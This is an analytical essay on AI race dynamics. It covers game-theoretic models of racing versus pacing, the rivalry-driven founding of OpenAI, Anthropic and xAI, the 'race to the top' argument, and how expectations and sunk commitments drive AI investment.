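The United States had more missiles than the Soviet Union. The false belief that the Soviets were ahead lasted for several years, partly because it suited powerful people on both sides. Khrushchev wanted to look strong, the US Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the Soviet lead, but he kept them secret.

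The United States had already made such missiles a top priority in 1955, so belief in the gap was not why it had them, but it probably affected how many the country built. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. But most of the build-up came after 1961, when officials already knew that the gap did not exist. Some of it must have come from fear of what the Soviet Union might build later and from the momentum of programmes already under way.

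The Soviet Union then built up its own forces, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The fear of 1957 had come true, as in Merton's example of two nations that arm against each other. The American missiles were one reason for the Soviet buildup, and Khrushchev's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had been able to prove its boasts in public. This is hard to test. Sputnik publicly proved Soviet ability, and they agree that it made the Americans speed up their space programme. They say the difference is that the two countries were close in the space race, whereas Americans thought they were far behind in missiles. They give one historical example for each combination of secrecy and distance, which is enough to illustrate the theory but not to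 confirm it.

Mistakes about AI may be harder to correct. Satellite photographs could show how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. A government can test the models that a rival's companies sell, but it may know very little about the ones those companies keep private.

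### Which game AI resembles

People who want their country to race usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind this view: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals); a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing or is likely to. The paper starts with payoffs that make racing the best choice and then changes them in three steps. The last row here follows from the paper's numbers.

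| | Advocates' view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| **You race alone** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rival races alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Racing is better if *q* is** | Any value | Any value | Above 0 | Above 2/3 |

The first change reflects several separate dangers, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive war. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them.

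The second change reflects doubts about how much the winner would gain. Dominating a rival might require being many generations ahead, and a rival who was falling behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. The short essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that unless a winner with a lead of a year or two did something drastic, such as attacking the rival's computers, bombing its laboratories or trying to buy it off, the rival would catch up.

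These two changes do not produce an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that after the second one, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly true because racing and pacing have the same payoff against a rival who is certain to pace. But pacing never has a higher payoff, so the slightest suspicion would be a reason to race. Only the third change, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, makes pacing the better choice for a side that is confident enough its rival will pace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this change by the benefits of cooperation, such as sharing safety research and reducing the risk of war. They also warn readers to rely on the order of the numbers and not their size, so the threshold of two thirds does not estimate how much suspicion real governments could tolerate.

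Their argument therefore depends on whether a government would rather have both sides hold back than win alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it should, using the assumptions of people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. On these assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it more power than a democracy could safely contain. The paper concludes that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

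This argument is strong against anyone who thinks superintelligence would be all-powerful but the race to build it would be manageable. It is weaker against people who expect a smaller, more gradual advantage, although they also have less reason to fear coming second. The danger to democracy may not deter the people who make the decision, because a president or party leader who expected to control the system might see the extra power as a benefit.

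*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. In this model, strategic defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one, so each country cuts safety work to the minimum to go faster. This may well describe how some leaders think, but the formula has no term for disaster. More capability improves a country's score whatever its rival does, so the conclusion that countries will race is already in the assumptions.

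Advocates of racing have a better reply that does not need a prisoner's dilemma. Losing to a hostile power might be permanent, and no intelligence service can be sure what a rival is doing. Suppose that pacing alone is worth −10 in the game at the start of this section, and the other values stay the same. It is still an assurance game, but racing is now the better choice if the chance that the rival will race is more than one in thirteen, about 8%. Few governments are confident enough about an adversary to put the chance below that. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects competition to intensify as countries approach AGI amid a wider US-China rivalry, which would make such confidence even rarer.

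But the same reasoning applies to disaster. If a race between two countries would also be worth −10, because they would probably lose control of the AI, then a country whose rival races gets −10 whether it races or paces. Pacing is therefore never the worse choice, and the reply works only for people who think losing to a rival is clearly worse than a race between the two.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this comparison the centre of their model. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence be larger than that. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. Four situations can result:

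- **Harmony:** the cost of catastrophe is so high that both states pause, whatever they expect of each other.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

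A change in expectations can start or stop a race only in the third case. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving as more people come to fear losing control. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's conclusion also depends on the size of a harm that nobody can measure. As in Grace's simpler game, the choice between racing and pausing depends largely on how dangerous people think AI is.

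Rivals may also disagree about which game they are in. If one government thinks it is in an assurance game and the other thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the second will race. The first will then race too, if it understands how the second sees things. Because restraint requires both governments, one that believes strongly enough in the prize can start a race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that any country faces a rival that is certain to race no matter what, and they do not say whether a country in that position should race. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race, so the belief that a race is coming could become self-fulfilling. Whether China is already racing is a separate question, but the rival's response matters here because the games so far have treated *q* as something a government can only guess at. Suppose the rival sees what the government does and copies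 it with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, where racing alone is worth 5, pacing is now worth 4*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*. Pacing is better once *p* is above five sevenths, about 71%.

Even a prisoner's dilemma need not lead to a race if each side can see what the other is doing and respond in time. If a lead of a few months really did decide who dominates the world, a government could race in secret and win before its rivals could respond. But if rivals would have years to catch up, racing would mostly cause them to speed up too.

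## How fear of rivals founded and drove the AI companies

Some leading AI companies exist because their founders expected somebody worse to build advanced AI. They reasoned that if people were going to build it anyway, careful people should build it first. This replacement argument goes further than Norbert Wiener's worry about irresponsible engineers, because it is a reason to start a new project as well as to continue an old one.

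### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that this was "Probably worth a conversation", and they announced OpenAI that December. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

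In his email, Altman discussed whether AI would arrive and who would build it, but not when it would arrive or how Google might respond to a new competitor.

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In February 2016, Musk told a colleague that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that when his lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". Altman testified that OpenAI's founders started it partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (Fortune, 2026).

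The private messages are good evidence that fear of Google was one of the founders' motives, because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit. They don't show whether it was the main motive. Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who was known to fear AI, so he had reason to choose an argument that would appeal to him. Money mattered too. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. The trial did not settle what motivated the founders, because the jury rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

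In the same 2017 message, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. But they had the same concern about Musk, who was now asking for a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose.

### Why OpenAI had to grow

OpenAI was founded to stop Google from winning, so it needed a realistic chance of beating Google, and the founders' messages show how expensive this became. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion of funding instead of $100 million, "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, he proposed paying everyone $100,000 to $200,000 more a year. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every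 year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left its board the next month. Euronews (2026) reports OpenAI's account that he left to build a relevant competitor to DeepMind. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit, explaining that it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit.

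The founders knew that a race could be dangerous. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In a charter published that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise fits the replacement argument well, since people who only want the winner to be safe should not mind who wins. But the charter left OpenAI to decide which projects qualified, and it also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence.

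### Google's response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated a similar system, LaMDA, in 2021 but had given the public very little access to it. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. The New York Times reported that month that Google's management had declared a "code red".

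In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

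The timing is strong evidence that ChatGPT made Google hurry. Google's motive was most likely commercial, since most of its revenue came from advertising and a chatbot that answered questions directly could draw people away from its search engine. Its managers could have responded this way without believing that AGI was inevitable or that OpenAI was reckless. Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, so ChatGPT mainly affected when it did so and how carefully. But Altman had wanted OpenAI to exist so that Google would not build AGI first, and OpenAI's success led Google to move faster.

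### The founding of Anthropic and xAI

In 2020 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other employees left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting too much emphasis on commercial products over safety, according to Fortune. Anthropic's official justification is the replacement argument. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, that "if powerful AI is coming regardless," it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. They call this a "calculated bet" and acknowledge that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

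Statements like this show how Anthropic justifies itself now. They are weaker evidence of what its founders thought in 2020 than OpenAI's early emails are of what OpenAI's founders thought, because they come from a company with customers and a reputation. We can only infer how much Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI because of personal disagreements or because they wanted to run their own company.

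Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with staff from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI and aimed to "understand the true nature of the universe". Four months earlier he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months. The replacement argument could explain why he did both, because somebody who wants a pause and can't get one may decide to compete instead. But ambition or resentment of OpenAI would explain xAI just as well.

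Musk's testimony does little to clarify his motives. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money from it, but later acknowledged that his company xAI is for-profit. The judge had also remarked to the lawyers that Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

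### When a new company lowers the risk

The replacement argument can be right. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if only the existing companies build AI. A new company would have a 30% chance of taking the lead, and its lead would cut the risk to 10%. If the new company has no other effects, the total risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, three percentage points lower than without it.

But a new company may also make everyone hurry. If this adds *d* percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 17 + *d*, and entry helps only if *d* is below 3. More generally, the limit on *d* is the chance that the new company leads multiplied by the amount by which its lead would reduce the risk. This table gives the limit in percentage points for other assumptions:

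| Chance that the new company leads | Its lead cuts risk to 15% | Its lead cuts risk to 10% | Its lead cuts risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **30%** | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| **50%** | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The limits are low because the new company's greater care helps only if it wins, whereas the extra hurry does harm whoever wins. A company with no chance of leading would have a limit of zero. If Musk's estimate of December 2018 was right, OpenAI had to become much larger or lose this justification for existing. People who accept the replacement argument therefore come under pressure to spend more, even if they would have preferred a small laboratory.

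Founders also have to judge how careful they are, and they are likely to overestimate it. Suppose *d* is 2 and a founder wrongly believes the new company would be safer than the existing ones. The founder expects the risk to fall from 20% to 19%, but it rises to 22%. If two more founders make the same mistake and each adds two points, the risk reaches 26%, even though all three were trying to reduce it.

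The example compares founding a company with doing nothing, but founders have other choices. If the same people could cut the risk from 20% to 18% by campaigning for regulation, founding a company would be the better choice only if *d* were below 1. Altman considered both, and in June 2015 he told Musk that they should wait to release a letter on regulation until their laboratory was under way. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks AI companies made the race worse by stalling regulation. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He also thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, according to the same article.

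### How founders and critics judge the extra hurry

Founders and critics rarely put a number on *d*, but much of their disagreement is about its size. If Google was certain to build AGI anyway, as Altman assumed, one more laboratory would make little difference. This view had some basis in OpenAI's early years, when it was hardly large enough to set the pace for the whole industry. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600.

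Critics warned that OpenAI could still do harm. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents told Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research might "increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that it would make sense to share less as AGI came closer, and that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. In the example, OpenAI would then be adding to *d* with almost no chance of leading.

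*Racing to the Precipice* gives another reason to think *d* could be large. In its model, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners, so the arrival of a second team creates the race, and the founders' enmity towards DeepMind would make it more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same values, so their model leaves out the benefit that founders hope for. Google also had competitors, including Facebook, before OpenAI existed.

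Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best evidence that a new company can speed up an established one. We still can't use it to estimate *d*, because nobody knows how much releasing a chatbot earlier changed the risk of disaster. An early release may have helped by showing governments and the public what AI could do. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified as an expert witness for Musk, thought that whichever company developed AGI first would have a growing lead, and that the resulting "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity, according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

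Several companies were already competing when Anthropic and xAI appeared, so each may have added less hurry than OpenAI did. But a newcomer to a crowded field usually has a smaller chance of leading, which lowers the limit on *d* too.

### The race to the top

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a careful company can make AI safer even when somebody else leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The company aims to show that responsible practices are possible and then use market pressure to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its detailed accounts of the risks help the public oversee the industry.

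Amodei's main example of market pressure is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs it. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but believes this kind of pressure can counteract it.

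If Amodei is right, the earlier calculation leaves out a benefit. If the new company's influence lowers the risk by *t* points when another company leads, the total risk is 17 − 0.7*t* + *d*. When *t* is 2, entry helps as long as *d* is below 4.4, instead of 3.

The best evidence for the race to the top comes from safety frameworks, which set out how companies will test for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they will use. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Reviewing the results, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies introduced similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* agrees that company frameworks were a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European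 Union.

This shows that the practice spread, but not that Anthropic's example caused it. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also have produced similar frameworks. Meta's case fits that explanation. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies had promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, and Meta did so just in time, in February 2025. Anthropic's example may still have influenced what governments asked for.

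Most of the evidence on hiring comes from Amodei himself, who doesn't name the practices that spread or the companies that adopted them. Anthropic's reputation does attract people. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon who joined in 2026 because of it and later resigned, saying that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Hiring can also work against the race to the top. If the people who care most about safety gather in one company, they can't argue for it at the others, and OpenAI had fewer such people after Anthropic's founders left.

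Axios reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in early 2026, in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This is limited evidence that some customers reward a company for standing on principle, but it doesn't show that competitors copy it.

Market pressure probably works best for practices that cost little and are easy to see. Delaying a powerful model is expensive and hard to see. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with plans it could carry out whatever its competitors did, and with separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation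 "has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for. So Anthropic weakened its promise because of what it expected its competitors to do.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else releases one first. Anthropic has kept two conditional commitments for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. While it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case too, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. This is how a player in an assurance game behaves. But neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to race is greatest. Outside the two cases it commits to, Anthropic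 says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A company therefore cannot raise its chance of leading, or its influence on others, without also raising *d*. In the example, each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of leading lowers the risk by one point, so getting ahead is worthwhile only if it adds less than one point to *d*. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and he believes its record justifies the strategy. He doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors, and without that figure neither he nor his critics can show whether it has made AI safer overall. He now wants laws that would slow all the leading companies together, which would reduce the hurry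 without requiring any of them to fall behind.

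## How expectations of inevitable AI move investment

Companies that train leading AI models spend enormous sums before they know whether the models will be profitable, so they and their investors have to act on what they expect of the technology and of one another. Long before the current AI boom, sociologists were studying how such expectations direct money and work, in a field now called the sociology of expectations.

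### How a promise becomes a requirement

In *Promising technology* (1993), Harro van Lente argued that people convert promises about a technology into requirements. With his colleague Arie Rip, he also studied membranes that filter liquids and gases. Researchers in that field kept asking what Shell was planning, what Japan's programmes contained and how far Californian companies had got. The conversion goes roughly like this:

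1. Somebody promises that membranes will be important, which attracts attention and some money.
2. Other researchers and firms see people taking the promise seriously and worry about being left behind.
3. They start their own programmes, and justify them by pointing to their rivals.
4. Those programmes look like proof that the field matters, so the pressure on everyone else grows.

People who began by discussing what membranes could do end up discussing what their organization must do, and this can happen without anyone lying. One person in the field even took a university researcher's work on its history as a sign that membranes deserved attention. A general faith in progress also contributes to this shift. Managers who are sure that some new technology will be important only have to decide which one, and a manager who backs none may have to explain why.

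Van Lente's thesis also covers the worldwide race for high-definition television. The race shows that people can be right that a technology is coming and still waste money on the wrong form of it. High-definition television did arrive, but Japan and Europe had both backed analogue systems that digital broadcasting made obsolete.

Studies like these are good evidence of how engineers and managers justify their decisions, but weaker evidence that the promises caused the technology to develop, because nobody can observe how membranes would have fared without the promises. Membranes now remove salt from seawater on a large scale, so the promises were at least partly sound forecasts.

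### Moore's law as a shared target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. The prediction became known as Moore's law, and the chip industry began to base its plans on it.

The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* how Moore's law helps chip firms coordinate. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the machines and materials for each. They have to start work on a new generation of chips years ahead, without knowing exactly what the others are doing. A shared target solves this problem. A firm that makes machines for printing circuits can aim for the component size that the law implies for a given year, and trust its customers and other suppliers to do the same. The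 industry eventually published a roadmap with targets for almost every part of the process.

In a passage that a blog reposted in 2009, Disco and van der Meulen describe the effects of Moore's law. Laboratories made an extra effort when they were about to miss a target, firms designed products for chips that did not exist yet, and governments subsidized companies to help them keep up. Mody adds that even the heads of chip companies were largely locked into following the law because they believed their collaborators and competitors were. Moore, quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, said it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

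*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the right materials and equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and set up the roadmaps. This let them direct the pace of the whole industry and helped Intel dominate it until the mid-2010s.

It is harder to say how much of the progress came from belief. Kurzweil's plot showed that the computing speed a dollar could buy had been growing exponentially for decades before Moore's prediction, so belief in the law cannot explain the whole trend. Mollick (2006) notes that people treat Moore's law as the best example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubts that the law was as accurate as they suppose. People have also repeatedly reworded the law to fit events, which makes it look more reliable than it was. The shared target most likely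 made progress steadier, and perhaps faster, within physical limits.

### Deep hype

Chip makers shared a numerical target and a deadline, so everyone could see when they missed, but AGI has no agreed measure. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that this vagueness sustains enthusiasm for AGI. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilization in a future too distant and undefined for anyone to check them now.

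Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each gives promoters room to adjust the promise. A drug company has little left to sell if its medicine doesn't control blood sugar as promised, but a company that promises AGI can revise the date or the definition. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI financially, as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits.

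Vague promises suit venture capital, which invests in young companies that have no profits but might grow enormously. One huge success can pay for many failures, so investors have reason to prefer a company that might transform the economy to one that will probably do something modest. Belsunces Gonçalves says these investors encourage founders to overpromise, and cites the April 2025 round in which OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology start-up. The money then pays for laboratories and data centres, which make the promises more believable.

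This paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AI leaders. It does not examine how any investor reached a decision. Venture capital also explains the funding of start-ups much better than that of the largest spenders, which are established companies with big profits from advertising, software and shopping. The paper treats AGI as technically infeasible, a position that AI's achievements in 2026 have made very hard to defend. Its most useful point still holds, which is that a goal as vague as AGI can attract investors with different hopes. One who wants cheaper customer service and another who wants a cure for cancer can fund the same company, and neither has to give up when a particular forecast fails.

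### The fear of underinvesting

A company does not have to believe the promises to spend money on them. Suppose it must decide whether to build data centres before it knows whether AI will succeed commercially. If it builds and AI disappoints, it wastes an amount *C*. If it holds back and AI succeeds, it loses *L* in customers and profits. When the chance of success is *p*, building has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C* and holding back has an expected loss of *pL*. Building is therefore better when

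*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

When *C* is 100 and *L* is 900, the company should build if the chance of success is above 10%. It can therefore be right to spend the money even if it thinks AI will probably disappoint.

But *L* depends on what rivals do. If they build and the company doesn't, they may take its customers for good. If they hold back too, it can wait for better evidence and build later. Suppose *L* falls to 100 when rivals hold back. The threshold is then 50%. If the company isn't sure what they will do, the threshold lies in between:

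| Chance that rivals build | Expected *L* | Build if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 50% |
| 25% | 300 | 25% |
| 50% | 500 | 17% |
| 100% | 900 | 10% |

When the chance of success is above 50%, every company builds regardless of what it expects the others to do, so talk of a race doesn't change their decisions. When it is below 10%, nobody builds. In between, the companies are in an assurance game, where the belief that rivals will build can cause a company to build. If every company puts the chance of success at 30%, for example, each will build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the others will, and otherwise hold back. An executive who calls AI inevitable may be claiming both that AI will succeed, which raises *p*, and that rivals will build it anyway, which raises *L*.

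Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, has reasoned similarly. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), a Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" for Google. He said surplus equipment would last a long time and be useful elsewhere in the company, implying a low *C*. He also said failing to be at the front would have much more significant downsides, implying a high *L*. If "dramatically greater" meant ten times greater, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%.

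On the same call Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer, said businesses and governments that did not focus on technological advancement would be "left behind". This is van Lente's requirement in its plainest form, since it applies to everybody and Porat specified no particular use for the technology.

Pichai was answering an investor who doubted the spending, so he had a strong incentive to defend it. His claim also covered only Google, which can use spare computers for its search engine and YouTube. A start-up with no other business would have a much higher *C*. He did not explain why falling slightly behind would be so harmful. Earlier in the call, he had said that the leading models were converging on similar basic abilities, which suggests that a company in second place might not lose much.

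The model also treats a company as one person. An executive who misses AI while competitors profit from it may well lose their job, but one who overbuilds along with everyone else can blame the market. *L* may therefore be larger, and *C* smaller, for the executives who decide than for shareholders.

### What companies have spent and promised

In the quarter that Pichai was discussing, Alphabet's capital spending, the money it puts into lasting assets such as data centres, was $13 billion. Its plans for 2026 come to as much as $51 billion a quarter. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives these figures for the four largest spenders:

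| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| **Total** | **Up to about $740 billion** |

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had about $410 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The $725 billion expected for 2026 would be about 80% higher. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

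They have promised far more for later years. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by these four companies and Oracle. The total includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

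Anthropic has fewer resources and has made very large promises. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

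EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the $895.4 billion covers purchases and leases but excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors make up the difference.

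### How commitments make it costlier to slow down

Commitments lower the threshold for continuing in the earlier model. Suppose a company has signed contracts for 60 of the 100 it planned to spend, and cannot get that money back. Stopping now saves only 40, so the threshold becomes 40/(40 + *L*). It falls from 10% to about 4% if the company's rivals continue, and from 50% to about 29% if they stop.

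Suppose a company puts its chance of success at 30%. Before signing a contract, it would have held back if it had trusted its rivals to do the same. After signing, it will continue even if every rival stops. Suspicion of rivals may have led it to sign, but removing that suspicion no longer changes its decision. Hughes called this technological momentum, and here it happens without anyone being irrational. The company carries on because it correctly ignores money it cannot recover.

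Companies can recover some of the cost by renting out computers they don't need. This works well when one company slows down while others are still short of computing power. If they all slowed down together, few would want to rent, so commitments would be hardest to escape in the coordinated slowdown that advocates of pacing want.

However, a slowdown in AI capabilities would not necessarily leave data centres empty, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A company could train less and sell more. The cost of pacing therefore depends on whether customers would keep increasing their spending on existing models. Anthropic's commitments assume years of rapid growth, which would be harder to achieve without better models to sell. Agreeing to a date for pacing could be very expensive for a company in that position, even if it sincerely favours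 pacing.

### Whether investors foresaw progress or paid for it

The spending would look foolish if AI had stalled. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that most people expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Most of the forecasts here are from Todd's comparison:

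| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 (the *AI 2027* scenario) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
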